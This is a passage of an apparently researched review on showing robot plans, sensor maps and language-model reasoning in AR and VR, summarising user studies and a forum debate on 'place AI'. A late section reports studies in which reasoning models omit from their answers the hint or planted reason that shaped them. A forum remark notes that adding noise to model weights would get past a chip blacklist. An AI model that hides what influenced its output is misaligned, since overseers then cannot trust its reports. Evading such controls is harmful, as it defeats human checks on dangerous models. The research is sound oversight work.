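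These percentages rest on few guesses. The walls led to one error in 20 and the panels to four in 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The statistical tests compared each indicator with the 50% expected from tossing a coin, not with the score without an indicator. That 50% is too easy to beat, because the robot could see five eighths of the objects on average. Someone who assumed that it saw everything would have been right about 62.5% of the time, almost as often as participants were without an indicator. The walls and panels also always came last, after participants had already made three guesses. Still, practice alone is unlikely to explain 19 correct guesses out of 20, since nobody had received any feedback. The result for the eye sockets is also interesting because a manufacturer could build them into the robot, so nobody would need a headset.

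All four indicators mark only the horizontal limits of the view. An object between the walls can still be too high or too low for the camera, or the robot's software may fail to recognise it.

### What the robot believes is there

A mobile robot usually plans its route with a cost map, a grid of the floor in which each cell records how risky it would be to drive there. For *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction*, Tornberg, Torck and colleagues (2026) built a system for the Quest 3 headset that draws two such maps on the real floor. One comes from an earlier scan of the rooms, and the robot updates the other from its sensors as it drives. The headset can also show the points that the robot's laser scanner and depth camera have measured.

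With this display, a coloured patch on an empty stretch of floor means that the map contains an obstacle that isn't there. Without the overlay, a bystander would see only that the robot doesn't cross an empty room. Tornberg and colleagues report that when the robot's arm sticks out, the software can record it in the map as an obstacle, which prevents the robot from navigating properly. Their system therefore folds the arm in before the robot drives off.

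Such an overlay can also be in the wrong place, either because the headset has aligned the robot's map badly with the room or because the robot's estimate of its own position is wrong. Either error can make the robot's virtual outline appear 10 cm to the side of the real robot. A wrong position estimate is a fault in the robot, and the wearer should know about it before the robot moves. To tell the two errors apart, the wearer can check the walls. If the walls on the map line up with the real walls and only the robot's outline is off, the position estimate is probably wrong. If everything has shifted by the same amount, the headset's alignment is the more likely cause.

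People can also edit the robot's model of its surroundings. Tornberg and colleagues cite a VR system in which users added objects that a robot had missed and adjusted those it had perceived wrongly. Users found it easier and more useful than a flat screen. They also cite mixed-reality systems that let people without technical training correct how a service robot had categorized objects, with less effort than when the robot gave feedback only in speech.

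### Drawing a motion before it happens

For an arm, a motion planner typically produces a list of joint angles, one set for each moment of the movement. To draw the arm, the software has to turn these angles into positions. Take an arm that moves in a vertical plane and has two segments, an upper arm 40 cm long and a forearm 30 cm long. If the shoulder raises the upper arm 30 degrees above the horizontal and the elbow turns the forearm up by a further 60 degrees, the hand is at

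x = 40 cos 30° + 30 cos 90° ≈ 34.6 cm outwards

y = 40 sin 30° + 30 sin 90° = 50 cm upwards

from the shoulder. Real arms often have six or seven joints and move in three dimensions, but the principle is the same. The software repeats the calculation for every segment and draws a transparent copy of the arm in that pose. It then converts the result from the robot's coordinates to the room's, using the position and orientation of the robot's base. If the orientation is wrong by 2 degrees, the hand of an arm reaching out 80 cm appears almost 3 cm from its true place. An arm that will just miss a glass may then appear to hit it, or the other way round.

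The designer must also choose how much of the motion to show. Tornberg and colleagues draw a single transparent copy of the robot in its final pose and remove it after a while to avoid clutter. This shows where the hand will stop but not what the elbow will pass on the way. Drawing copies along the whole path shows both, but fills the view with overlapping arms. For driving, a line on the floor is enough. Their system uses a green line for the overall route, which the robot computes once, and a blue line for the next stretch, which it recomputes continuously to avoid new obstacles.

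*Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of the idea. Thirty-two people judged whether planned motions of a Baxter robot's arm would hit blocks on a table, which were arranged so that it was difficult to see all of them from one place. Everyone judged the same 14 motions under three conditions. Through a HoloLens, they saw a row of blue virtual arms above the real table. On a monitor, they saw similar virtual arms with a 3D scan of the table, which they could turn with a mouse and keyboard. Without any visualisation, they watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

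Participants were right in 76% of cases with the headset, 66% with the monitor and 60% with no visualisation. The headset's advantage over the monitor was ten percentage points, which Rosen and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 16%. The monitor was not significantly better than no visualisation. Participants also decided 7.4 seconds faster with the headset than with the monitor, a reduction of 62%, which implies about 4.5 seconds per motion instead of 12.

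Accuracy alone can mislead if people have a habit of answering "collision" when in doubt. Rosen and colleagues therefore also calculated

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of colliding motions that a person recognises, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless motions that they wrongly call collisions, and z converts each rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Someone with 80% hits and 20% false alarms gets a d′ of about 1.7. Someone who says "collision" equally often in both cases gets zero, however often they say it. The average was 1.79 with the headset, 0.94 with the monitor and 0.82 with no visualisation, so participants did tell the motions apart better.

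Part of the headset's advantage may come from seeing the real blocks rather than from the virtual arms, since monitor users saw the blocks only in a scan from one depth camera. In practice this is a good argument for AR, because a person looking at the real table can notice an object that the robot's sensors missed. Even so, headset users misjudged about one motion in four. The task was deliberately difficult, but a person who made errors that often when approving a robot's motions would be a poor safeguard on their own.

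### Headsets, phones and sensor data in 2026

Two studies from September 2026 used AR with robots that moved around a room. In Tornberg and colleagues' study, ten people steered a one-armed robot and had it carry a coffee cup and a sandwich between three tables for ten minutes in each of four conditions. In the AR condition, the headset kept the view of the room clear and left out robot data that the wearer could see directly. In VR, the robot's camera image, maps and measured points replaced the room. An intermediate condition, augmented virtuality, added simple virtual surfaces for the real walls and furniture. In the adaptive condition, the system did not switch modes itself, but participants could press a button at any time to switch between these three modes and two others.

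| Condition | Objects grasped | Objects placed | Mental demand | Usability, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 3.3 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 67.8 |
| Augmented virtuality | 2.4 | 1.7 | 14.1 | 38.8 |
| VR | 2.2 | 2.3 | 14.8 | 36.0 |
| Free switching | 3.6 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 68.0 |

Tornberg and colleagues conclude that letting people switch modes improves results, but free switching did not differ significantly from plain AR in performance or workload. The only significant pairwise difference in objects grasped was between free switching and VR, and there was none in objects placed. Participants who could switch spent 498 of the 600 seconds in the AR mode, so free switching and plain AR were similar in practice.

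The study provides stronger evidence that showing all of a robot's sensor data makes the work harder when the operator can see the room anyway. Mental demand was nearly twice as high in the two conditions that hid the camera view. Some participants switched on the robot's map while sending the robot from table to table, and one said the map helped them give more precise directions. When they wanted to grasp something, they almost always went back to the clear view. With ten participants, the study could also have missed a real benefit from switching.

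The other study, *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026), compared AR with a phone. Thirty people worked with a robot dog in a cluttered room that stood in for a collapsed building. The dog went ahead to find the tables that had tasks, and the person followed and did them. For half the participants, AR glasses showed a red ball above the robot, visible through furniture, and red arrows on the floor along the next 4.5 m of its path. The glasses also marked the next table and displayed a small map. The other half had the same information on a phone map, but also wore the glasses so that the researchers could track their eyes.

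Three times during the session, the researchers blanked the display, stopped the robot and asked six questions. These tested whether participants knew what was there, what it meant and what would happen next, both for the robot and for the surroundings. At the first stop, 13 of the 15 AR users knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. AR users were no better than phone users at understanding what the robot was doing or predicting where it would go, although the display showed its future path on the floor in front of them. They were also no better at noticing hazards, such as a remote-controlled car crossing their way.

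This seems to conflict with the study by Rosen and colleagues, in which AR made predictions more accurate, but the difference in tasks may explain the results. Whether an arm will hit a block depends on height and depth, which are hard to judge on a flat screen. An app can show a path across the floor on a map with little loss of detail. Qu and colleagues also took care to give both groups the same information, whereas the monitor in Rosen's study showed a poorer picture of the blocks. AR may therefore help people predict a robot's motion mainly when the motion is hard to show on a flat screen.

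Both results provide little evidence about how well people oversee a robot that makes mistakes. In the study by Qu and colleagues, a researcher drove the dog along a fixed route and triggered its discoveries by hand, so the displayed path was always the intended one. An experiment on oversight would have to include some wrong plans and count how many people caught them in time.

### Correcting a plan

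Finding a fault is useful only if the person can do something about it. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that covers the whole process, from finding a fault to correcting it, for two robot arms at a table. The system shows the plan in a simulation on an ordinary screen, not in AR, but an AR system would need the same steps.

A camera first locates the objects, and the software places copies of them in the simulation. The user then types a request, for example to set the table with a bowl in the middle and a cup to its upper left. A language model, GPT-5.1, receives the request, the positions of the objects and a list of actions the arms can perform. It returns a sequence of actions, each with settings such as which arm to use and where to put the object. A "pick and place" action consists of two movements towards the object, closing the gripper, four more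 movements, opening the gripper and a final movement away. Before anything moves, the software checks that the gripper will be close enough to the object and that the arms won't hit each other or anything else.

Suppose the simulation shows the cup landing too far from the bowl. The user steps through the actions and sees that the arm picks up the right cup but puts it down in the wrong spot. They open that action and change the coordinates, while a red arrow in the simulation shows the new position. When they run the plan again, the cup lands in the right place, but the arm nudges the bowl on its way. The simulation shows this because it includes physics. The user corrects that too, or goes back to an earlier version of the plan, and sends the plan to the real arms only when the simulation looks right.

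The second check matters because one correction can cause another fault, and how much the user has to recheck depends on what they changed:

| Fault | What the person edits | What the system has to work out again |
|---|---|---|
| The robot takes the jug for the mug | Object label | The steps, the goals and the paths |
| The robot picks up the mug before opening the fridge | Order of the steps | The paths from the changed step onwards |
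| The mug will end up on the wrong shelf | Goal position | The path to the shelf and whatever follows |
| The arm passes too close to a glass | Path | The movement past the glass |

A new typed request is the most sweeping change, because the language model may write a different plan. Six participants in the SHRIMP study complained that similar requests had produced different plans. Someone who rewords a request in order to move the cup 5 cm may therefore get a plan that corrects the cup's position but misplaces the spoon, which was fine before.

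Schroder and colleagues had 35 people each do one of three kitchen tasks with three versions of the system. One version had all the features, a view-only version showed just the main steps and did not let people edit them, and a third hid the plan, so users could only reword their request. Participants felt more in control with the full version than with the plan hidden (3.50 against 3.15 out of 5) and found the robot more transparent (4.77 against 4.34 out of 7). The view-only version did not differ significantly from the other two on either measure. The full version also took more effort than the view-only version (a workload of 37.9 against 29.9 out of 100).

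The added control did not significantly improve success at the tasks, although participants revised their plans almost seven times with the full version and fewer than four times with the others. The tasks were short, and participants had little practice and only ten minutes to plan, so the study may have been both too easy and too rushed. Participants also didn't always choose the right kind of edit. Some who could not get an object into the right place kept rewording their request when changing one number would have worked.

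AR could help a lot here, because people find it easier to point to a place than to give its coordinates. In the system by Tornberg and colleagues, the wearer can drag a virtual copy of the gripper to where the real one should go. When they let go, the planner computes a path. In a second mode, the arm follows the copy continuously, which the researchers preferred because it was more predictable. This mode is better for steering the arm directly, but it gives the wearer no chance to inspect the plan.

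### Predicting that a plan will fail

Checking a robot's plan takes time, and a simulation could help by pointing out likely failures. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes a system that automatically builds a simulation from a robot's map of its surroundings. The system finds or generates a three-dimensional model of each object, and a language model lists what the robot could do with it, such as open or slice it. Simple rules then determine when each action is possible. To open a fridge, for example, the robot must be near it and have a free hand.

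Gauthier and colleagues showed 93 people videos, not AR overlays, and asked them to predict whether a robot's plan would succeed. One version showed the points the robot had measured, from several angles, and the other showed a simulation of the robot carrying out the plan. They report that with the simulation, people were up to 18% better at recognising plans that broke one of the rules. In one such plan, a one-armed robot had to put a mug in a fridge but picked up the mug before opening the door, which left it no free hand to open the door. People may overlook this fault because they would have a second hand free.

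This improvement is less impressive than it sounds. The simulation could display an error message when a plan broke a rule, and every such plan did fail, so people only had to believe the message. The study included only two plans in which every action worked but the outcome might still be wrong, and for these the improvement was not significant. A person's judgement matters most in such cases, because no rule catches them.

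The simulation's benefit was clearer for the planning software. Gauthier and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write plans for five tasks, five times each, with up to five rounds of feedback from the simulation. The share of successful plans rose from 24% to 88%. For the smaller GPT-5 Mini, it rose from 8% to 48%. The feedback included rule-based error messages and an assessment from a second language model, which compared the scene before and after the plan to check whether the result was correct and safe. For instance, this second model flagged a plan in which the robot would cut vegetables close to a person. It also made mistakes, such as requiring a tower of blocks to be inside a box when nobody had asked for that.

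Software can therefore check a plan for many faults before a person sees it, but it cannot easily find errors in the map itself. PerceptTwin's simulation contains only what the robot has recorded, so if the robot has overlooked a glass, the simulated arm moves freely through the space where the glass stands. A person watching the same motion in AR would see the virtual arm pass through the real glass. This is the strongest reason to show plans in the room. It also suggests using a simulation to check the plan against the map and a person to check the map against the room, though none of these studies tried that combination.

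Simulated pictures can omit changes as well. When the robot in PerceptTwin slices a pepper, the text description of the scene changes but the pepper on screen stays whole. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the robot had failed.

### What a displayed plan leaves out

A planned path shows accurately what the robot will do, provided that the robot carries out the plan it displays, but it doesn't explain why. With a conventional planner, the reason is often easy to find. If the path makes a detour across an empty floor, the wearer can switch on the cost map and look for the obstacle the robot is avoiding. By contrast, the list of steps in SHRIMP doesn't show why the language model chose those steps or that order.

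Learned policies widen the gap. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, often without a separate map or list of steps that a display could show. Schroder and colleagues call such models "black-boxes" for this reason. None of the studies above tested a display on a robot controlled by such a model.

AR could still show part of what such a policy will do. Many policies produce a short run of commands at a time and then process a new image. The software can convert these commands into arm positions with the same geometry as before and draw them. If the run covers one second and the hand moves at half a metre a second, the wearer sees at most the next 50 cm of motion. Participants in the study by Rosen and colleagues needed about 4.5 seconds to judge a motion with a headset, so one second leaves very little time to react. To give the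 wearer time to object, the robot would have to pause or move slowly, or a second model would have to predict further ahead, and its prediction might be wrong.

If the policy involves some randomness, the software could also run it several times on the same image and draw all the resulting paths. If the paths split between two mugs, the wearer would know that the robot may take either. Paths that all lead to one mug would not guarantee that it is the right one, since the policy may favour the same wrong mug every time.

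Neither display explains the robot's choice. A saliency map of the camera image would suggest which regions mattered, though such maps have weaknesses. The wearer can also experiment, as with the cans in the pantry. If the drawn path leads to the red mug, they can swap it with the white one and see whether the path follows the colour or stays with the position. The robot doesn't have to move during this test, so it won't break anything if its plan is wrong.

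## Making a language model's reasoning or knowledge explorable as a space

AR can show a robot's planned path in the room where the robot will move. A language model's reasoning about a tax law question has no position in the room, so anyone who wants to show it in AR has to invent one.

There are three proposed ways to make a language model's reasoning or knowledge explorable as a space. The first is to display as objects the steps and sources of an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as web search. Researchers have built displays of reasoning steps on flat screens. The second is to turn a model's internal representations into a world that people can walk through. This is only a proposal, although existing tools show small parts of a model's internals. The third is to put people and AI agents in one shared environment, which two artists have built.

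### Steps and sources as objects

Many language models write out their working before they answer. This text, the *reasoning trace*, often runs to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and few people will read all of it. *ReTrace* (2025) describes a system in which a language model divides a trace into steps, summarises them and groups them by kind of reasoning. The user sees the steps in order and can open each one for detail. In a study, 18 people, some from outside computing, understood the reasoning better and reported a lower workload with the system than with the raw text. The study compared the system with the full trace, so a short written summary might have helped as much.

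ReTrace is a flat display. In AR, software could put a reasoning step next to the object it concerns. If an assistant plans a dinner while the wearer is in the pantry, the step "found chickpeas" could appear at the can, where the wearer can check it. The step "compared two recipes" doesn't correspond to any place in the room, so its card could go anywhere. AR therefore adds information mainly for steps that concern objects in the room.

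A language model can also build the scene. *Large Language Models as Visualization Agents for Immersive Binary Reverse Engineering* (2025) describes a VR system for people who work out what a program does without its source code. The model, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, queries analysis tools and returns a description of three-dimensional shapes, which the headset draws. The shapes show the program, not the model's reasoning about it. If the model misreads the program, the user sees the mistake as a shape that looks as solid as the others.

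### The "place AI" proposal

The idea of a model that people can walk through comes from ank, a pseudonymous author on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. *ank's Shortform* compares a chatbot to a librarian who has stolen almost everything humanity has produced, lets nobody into the library and hands out short quotations. It compares an AI agent to a librarian who also enters people's homes and changes things there. In ank's view, it is unfair and dangerous that AI systems can reach into people's world while people cannot reach into theirs. The proposed remedy is to let people explore the whole model in something like a computer game, perhaps set in a digital copy of Earth so that it feels familiar, and take out only what they want.

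In ank's example, a player stands next to a monkey, which serves as the prompt. The objects around it are possible continuations, and the likelier ones are closer. When the player steps towards the nearest object, a pair of chewing lips, the text becomes "monkey chews". A banana is then close by, an apple is a little further off and an old tyre is on the horizon, because monkeys rarely chew tyres. A related idea, the "Multiversal Typewriter", would show hundreds or thousands of possible next words as shapes, several steps ahead, and let the writer make every choice.

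ank argues that a trained model is a file of numbers and, like a statue, has no goals and takes no actions. If only people act, no AI can take control from them. ank calls such static AIs "by definition safe", but grants that people can make them unsafe. *Effective Utopia and Narrow Way There*, a longer post by ank, adds that people don't need a superintelligent agent as an intermediary. To serve them well, the agent would have to map out the possible futures anyway, and people could explore that map themselves, at their own pace. ank would outlaw agents that run for more than a few minutes until someone proves mathematically that they are safe.

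Other forum users were doubtful. One of them, daijin, argued that people prefer chatbots to libraries because getting an answer out of dense source texts takes work, and that putting a simulated planet around the texts would not reduce that work. daijin suggested breaking texts into short statements, each with its conditions attached, and searching those instead.

daijin also pointed out that language models state falsehoods, with an example in which GPT-4 described a substance called K-theanine that does not exist. This is a bigger problem for place AI than the exchange brought out. ank's library consists of the model, not of the books it learned from, so a visitor could find K-theanine on the shelf beside real substances.

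In the comments on *Give Neo a Chance*, another of ank's posts, cousin_it found the scenario interesting as creative writing. Vladimir objected that the proposal needed a sketch of how any of it could happen. Vladimir argued that the difficulty was not technical, because the way society works prevents humanity from simply refraining from building dangerous AI, and it would also be an obstacle to place AI. ank replied that place AI could be done but might take longer than agentic AI with general human-level abilities.

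Under ank's enforcement plan, makers of graphics chips would block dangerous models. Buck noted that adding a tiny amount of noise to a model's weights would get it past a blacklist. ank then proposed that the chip instead check models against a list of approved ones. Winston objected that having a chip run a model and output only text or pictures restates the old problem of the "oracle", an AI confined to answering questions, without solving it. Winston also criticised ank for promising complete safety and then defending partial security.

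ank is right that a file of weights does nothing by itself, and a model that cannot send email or run code has fewer ways to cause harm. But the choice that place AI leaves to people may be small in practice. A player who always steps to the nearest object produces exactly the text that the model would write if it always picked the likeliest token. At two seconds a step, a 500-token answer takes almost 17 minutes, so players would be tempted to do just that, or to have software do the walking. Opening the library fully also means that anyone can copy the model and run it as an agent. If a company keeps the file and lets people only visit, it still decides what they see.

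### Why a static map is not the computation

The claim that the place can be static has a deeper problem. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, explain the distinction it overlooks. Training fixes a model's weights. Each input then passes through the layers and produces fresh activations, which determine the next word. Take a single artificial neuron with two inputs, a and b:

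activation = ReLU(2a − 3b)

Suppose a neuron has inputs a and b with weights 2 and −3, and its activation is 0 whenever the weighted sum is negative. If a = 2 and b = 1, the sum is 1 and so is the activation. If a = 1 and b = 1, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. A display of the weights looks the same in both cases, although the neuron passes on a signal only in the first.

The monkey's surroundings change in the same way. In a story set in a tyre factory, the tyre should be much closer, because the model's prediction depends on all the preceding text. A fixed map would need a separate place for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that means 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, places for texts of just ten tokens. The practical alternative is to run the model after every step and rearrange the objects, but then the player is walking through the output of a running model. The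 only part of the safety argument that still holds is that a person decides whether each next step happens, which is also true of a writing tool that suggests a word and waits.

Several tools already show parts of a language model's computation on ordinary screens. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) translates the model's internal state at each layer into words and draws the flow of information between components as bands. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) is a teaching tool with a similar flow diagram. To avoid overloading the user, it shows only one of the model's repeated blocks at a time, and only one attention head (a component that relates words to one another) within that block.

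### Geography inside language models

Some internal representations do have a spatial structure that a headset could show. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They fed in 39,585 names of places and saved the activations at the last token of each name, a list of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers depending on the model. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts coordinates from activations:

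ŷ = aW

Here a is the list of activations, ŷ is the predicted latitude and longitude, and W is a table of weights. The researchers chose W to make the errors small on one set of places, then tested it on others. With the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in coordinates worldwide, 86% within the United States and 36% within New York City.

The probe itself might supply much of this geography. If the model recorded only which country a place is in, a probe fitted to the correct coordinates could still learn where each country lies and place every town at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out whole countries when fitting the probe and tested it on those. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. This error rose from 7% to 16%, where guessing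 would give 50%. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but not the right position. The model thus seems to hold some real geography, while the probe memorises part of the conversion into map coordinates.

De Sabbata and colleagues examined Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, without predicting coordinates. They gave it 20,343 place names from the UK, Italy and four US states and checked whether neighbouring places produce similar activations. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into simpler *features*, and found features whose strength follows geographic patterns.

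A designer could use such a probe to place city names on a virtual globe, where a misplaced city would be easy to spot. But Gurnee and Tegmark stress that a probe can recover information the model never uses, so they also looked for individual neurons that track location and intervened on them. The probe also needs known coordinates to learn from, which exist for cities but not for monkeys or bananas.

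### What three dimensions leave out

For concepts without coordinates, a common approach is principal component analysis. It finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along these directions and there are d of them, a three-dimensional display keeps the share

(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

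If the variance were spread evenly, this would be 3/d. With 1,000 dimensions, three would keep 0.3% and lose the other 99.7%.

Real representations spread their variance less evenly. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports that in a version of Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the first 50 components held 47% of the variance for toxic texts and 40% for safe ones, compared with 1.2% for an even spread. For the toxic texts, the first three components must hold at least 2.8% of the variance, which is their proportional share of the 47%, and less than 47%. A three-dimensional display of these texts therefore loses between 53% and about 97% of the variance.

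*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found more concentration. In six models, 30 components out of roughly 5,000 dimensions held 40% to 90% of the variance. The prompts covered only six narrow tasks, such as naming the capital of a country, and the variance would probably be spread across more components with more varied texts.

The components that capture the most variance can still miss the structure a viewer wants to see. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the first several components mostly sorted the names by type. A world built from the top three might therefore put cities in one valley and lakes in another, without showing the geography that the probe recovered. Even a single distinction can require many more than three components. In the Llama-3.1 measurements, it took 28 to capture 90% of what separated toxic texts from safe ones.

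Projecting points onto fewer axes can also shorten the distances between them, but never lengthen them. Two concepts that lie 1 unit apart in the three displayed dimensions and 7 units apart in the hidden ones look like neighbours, although their true distance is √(1² + 7²) ≈ 7.1. With this kind of projection, a visitor can trust that objects far apart on the display are far apart in the model, but objects that look close may not be. Some popular methods for drawing such maps are nonlinear and don't guarantee that objects far apart on the display are far apart in the model.

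*ConceptViz* (2025) shows how distance on a map of a model's features can mislead someone exploring it. Its developers tested the tool, which has a flat display, with 12 computer science students. In their example, a user finds a feature that responds to superhero names and notices another one close to it on the map. The neighbour responds to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. Most of the related features are far away and have poor labels. The user finds this out because the tool lets people try new texts on a feature. A map that people walk through would need the same function.

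### Neural networks in headsets

Before 2023, researchers who used headsets to show neural networks mostly showed ones that recognise images. Inkarbekov, Monahan and Pearlmutter (2023), in *Visualization of AI Systems in Virtual Reality*, reviewed 18 studies. They found many ways of drawing a network, no agreement on which works best and a need for more comparisons. They warn that viewing complex data in a headset is mentally demanding. According to one study they cite, earlier VR tools could not draw the popular image network ResNet50 because it was too large. ResNet50 is hundreds of times smaller than Mistral 7B.

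Feijoo-Garcia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since run a controlled comparison in which they taught 56 people, most of them computer science students, how a small network recognises handwritten digits. One group used an AR version on a Quest 3, which showed the layers in an arc around each participant's real desk. These participants could draw a digit and watch the activations change. The other group had the same lesson on a laptop.

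| Measure | AR headset (29 people) | Laptop (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 6 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.1 | 57.9 |
| Time on the lesson | 724 s | 579 s |

People liked the AR version better and spent 25% longer on it, but didn't learn measurably more. Based on the published averages and spreads, the headset group's true average score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 of a question lower to 0.35 of a question higher than the other group's. Feijoo-Garcia and colleagues considered 64 participants in total enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but comparing two groups requires about 64 in each.

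*Spatial Exploration Behavior in XR Learning*, by Gu, Zhang and colleagues, analysed how the same people moved. Headset users moved their pointer 132.5 m on average, against 9.5 m for the mouse, and turned their heads by the equivalent of 27 full rotations. The 14-fold gap doesn't measure curiosity, because sweeping a laser pointer across a surrounding display covers more distance than moving a mouse. Gu and colleagues note that a lot of movement can also mean that someone is lost, and that engaging pictures can create "illusions of understanding". For place AI, this means that enjoying a walk through a model would not show that the visitor had understood it.

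### People and AI agents in one environment

*LLMscape* (Haider and Zhang, 2025) describes an installation in which people and AI agents share a landscape, without exposing the model's internals. Visitors reshape a sandbox with their hands and talk to characters living in an island world projected onto the sand. In the version shown at Chronus Art Center in Shanghai, the characters were a woman, a boy and a flamingo, each controlled by a language model with its own memory and temperament. The most recent version uses GPT-4.

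The software gives each character information about the time of day, who is nearby and what is happening physically. The characters perceive a visitor's digging as a tremor and a hand above the sand as a shadow. Each character periodically reviews its memories and makes plans, and a record of its recent actions determines how tired it is. It can then do things such as talk to another character, pile up sand, take a nap or dance. The artists deliberately withheld a full description of the world and any set goal, so the characters had to work out the island's rules from what happened to them, and they never arrived at a definitive account.

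Visitors and characters share the sand but receive different information about it. When a hand reaches over the island, a visitor sees the hand, while the model receives a report of a shadow. If a character gives a strange explanation, the visitor can dig somewhere else and see whether the explanation changes. Being able to experiment like this is the main attraction of a shared environment for anyone who wants to understand an AI system, but Haider and Zhang did not test whether visitors learned anything from it.

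The artists' evidence consists of their observations of visitors and visitors' remarks. The work was shown at three exhibitions for more than two months in total and drew hundreds of participants. Without guidance, visitors tended to stand back and watch. One said that thought, gesture and the island's response felt like "one continuous current", and another described loneliness. The artists logged speech, plans and actions for about a month at Chronus Art Center, which lists the show's dates as 21 September to 20 October (*LLMscape*, 2024). They had not yet analysed these logs when they described the work. They report no comparison with another kind of display and no measure of understanding, trust or reliance.

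*A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap* (2026) describes a VR system in which a person selects objects and says how to change them, and a language model edits the scene. The researchers designed three scenes and three types of task to observe confabulations, the fluent but false output that such models sometimes produce. Some confabulations are easy to catch because the user can see the scene. For example, if the model reports that it has moved a chair, the user can check whether the chair has moved.

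Features that make an agent pleasant to interact with may also make it harder to inspect. *Wait for It* (2026) compared ways of covering the delay before an AI character in VR answers. Visible status indicators distracted people and made the character seem less human. Small gestures hid the delay and made the character seem more alive, and the paper recommends them. However, the indicator would be more useful to someone who wants to know whether the system is still searching or has stopped.

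### When written reasoning omits the cause

A display that shows an agent's steps as cards can be no more accurate than the text on the cards. Researchers test whether such text faithfully describes a model's reasoning by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model then picks B because of the remark, a faithful account would mention the remark.

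*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these cases, the hint's influence was visible in the reasoning trace but missing from the answer shown to the user. The rate was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1 (released in 2025) and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Some models might have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint, in which case the answer omitted nothing important. Even so, a display that draws only on visible answers would often leave out a cause that the trace contains.

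A model may not accurately report what influenced its answer when asked afterwards. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning, such as one arguing that the model should not mention Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. These planted reasons changed the output, but the models did not disclose them. The trace showed the cause because the researchers had put it there. In ordinary use, a trace may not include everything that influences the model's output.

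A trace may also mention a hint that made no difference. *Lie to Me* (2026) used three other language models to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only referred to it. An AR card reading "the user suggested B" would look the same in both cases. The judges saw at most 4,000 characters of each trace, so they could miss a decisive sentence in a longer one. Systems such as ReTrace also risk omitting such a sentence when they condense a trace, and cards small enough to float beside a can would need even shorter text.

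Placing these texts in the room therefore does not make them faithful. It may make them more convincing, because a tidy row of cards leading to an answer looks complete even when a cause is missing.

A log of an agent's actions is more dependable than the agent's account of its reasons, because the software that runs the agent can record every search and every page it opens without relying on the model's description. The log shows that the agent opened a page, but not whether the answer depended on it. To test that, a tester can remove the page and run the agent again, repeating the test several times because the agent's answers vary. If it recommends a chickpea curry in nine runs out of ten with a certain recipe page and in three out of ten without it, the page probably mattered. If two pages contain the same recipe, removing either one may change nothing, so the tester also has to remove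 both at once. An AR display could then size each source by its measured effect on the answer.

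## How spatial display changes reliance on AI advice

Advice about where to go, unlike a language model's reasoning, refers to a physical place, so an AR display can mark the recommended door or machine itself. The wearer doesn't have to match a dot on a map to a real place. That should leave more attention for judging the advice, but the mark may also make the advice look more convincing than it should. Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, compared advice shown in place with advice on a map. People who saw the advice in place made worse choices, took longer and relied on it less appropriately than people who saw it on a map, the opposite of what the team had expected.

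### Four coffee machines and 20 seconds

Thirty-two people aged 18 to 28 played busy employees who wanted a coffee as soon as possible. They stood in a real two-floor building, roughly 80 m by 80 m, wearing Apple's Vision Pro, a passthrough headset. In each trial the headset showed four virtual coffee machines, and participants had 20 seconds to name the one that would give them coffee soonest. The researchers told them to assume a walking speed of 1 m a second and a wait of 15 seconds for each person in the queue. With a walk of d metres and n people waiting, the time in seconds is

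T = d + 15n

A machine 30 m away with three people waiting takes 30 + 45 = 75 seconds. One that is 50 m away with one person waiting takes 50 + 15 = 65 seconds, so the farther machine is better. The distance d is the walking distance along corridors and stairs, not the straight-line distance.

In the X-ray condition, participants saw a life-size model of the building's interior through its walls. A cube marked each machine, and human figures stood in line beside it. In the minimap condition, the same headset showed a flat floor plan with symbols for the machines and queues. Both conditions used AR, so the study compares an embedded visualisation with a separate panel.

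Half the trials also included a suggestion from a simulated AI. Every trial had one best machine, two middling ones and one worst, which earned scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. In each block of eight trials, the AI suggested the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst once. Its average score was

(5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 0.75

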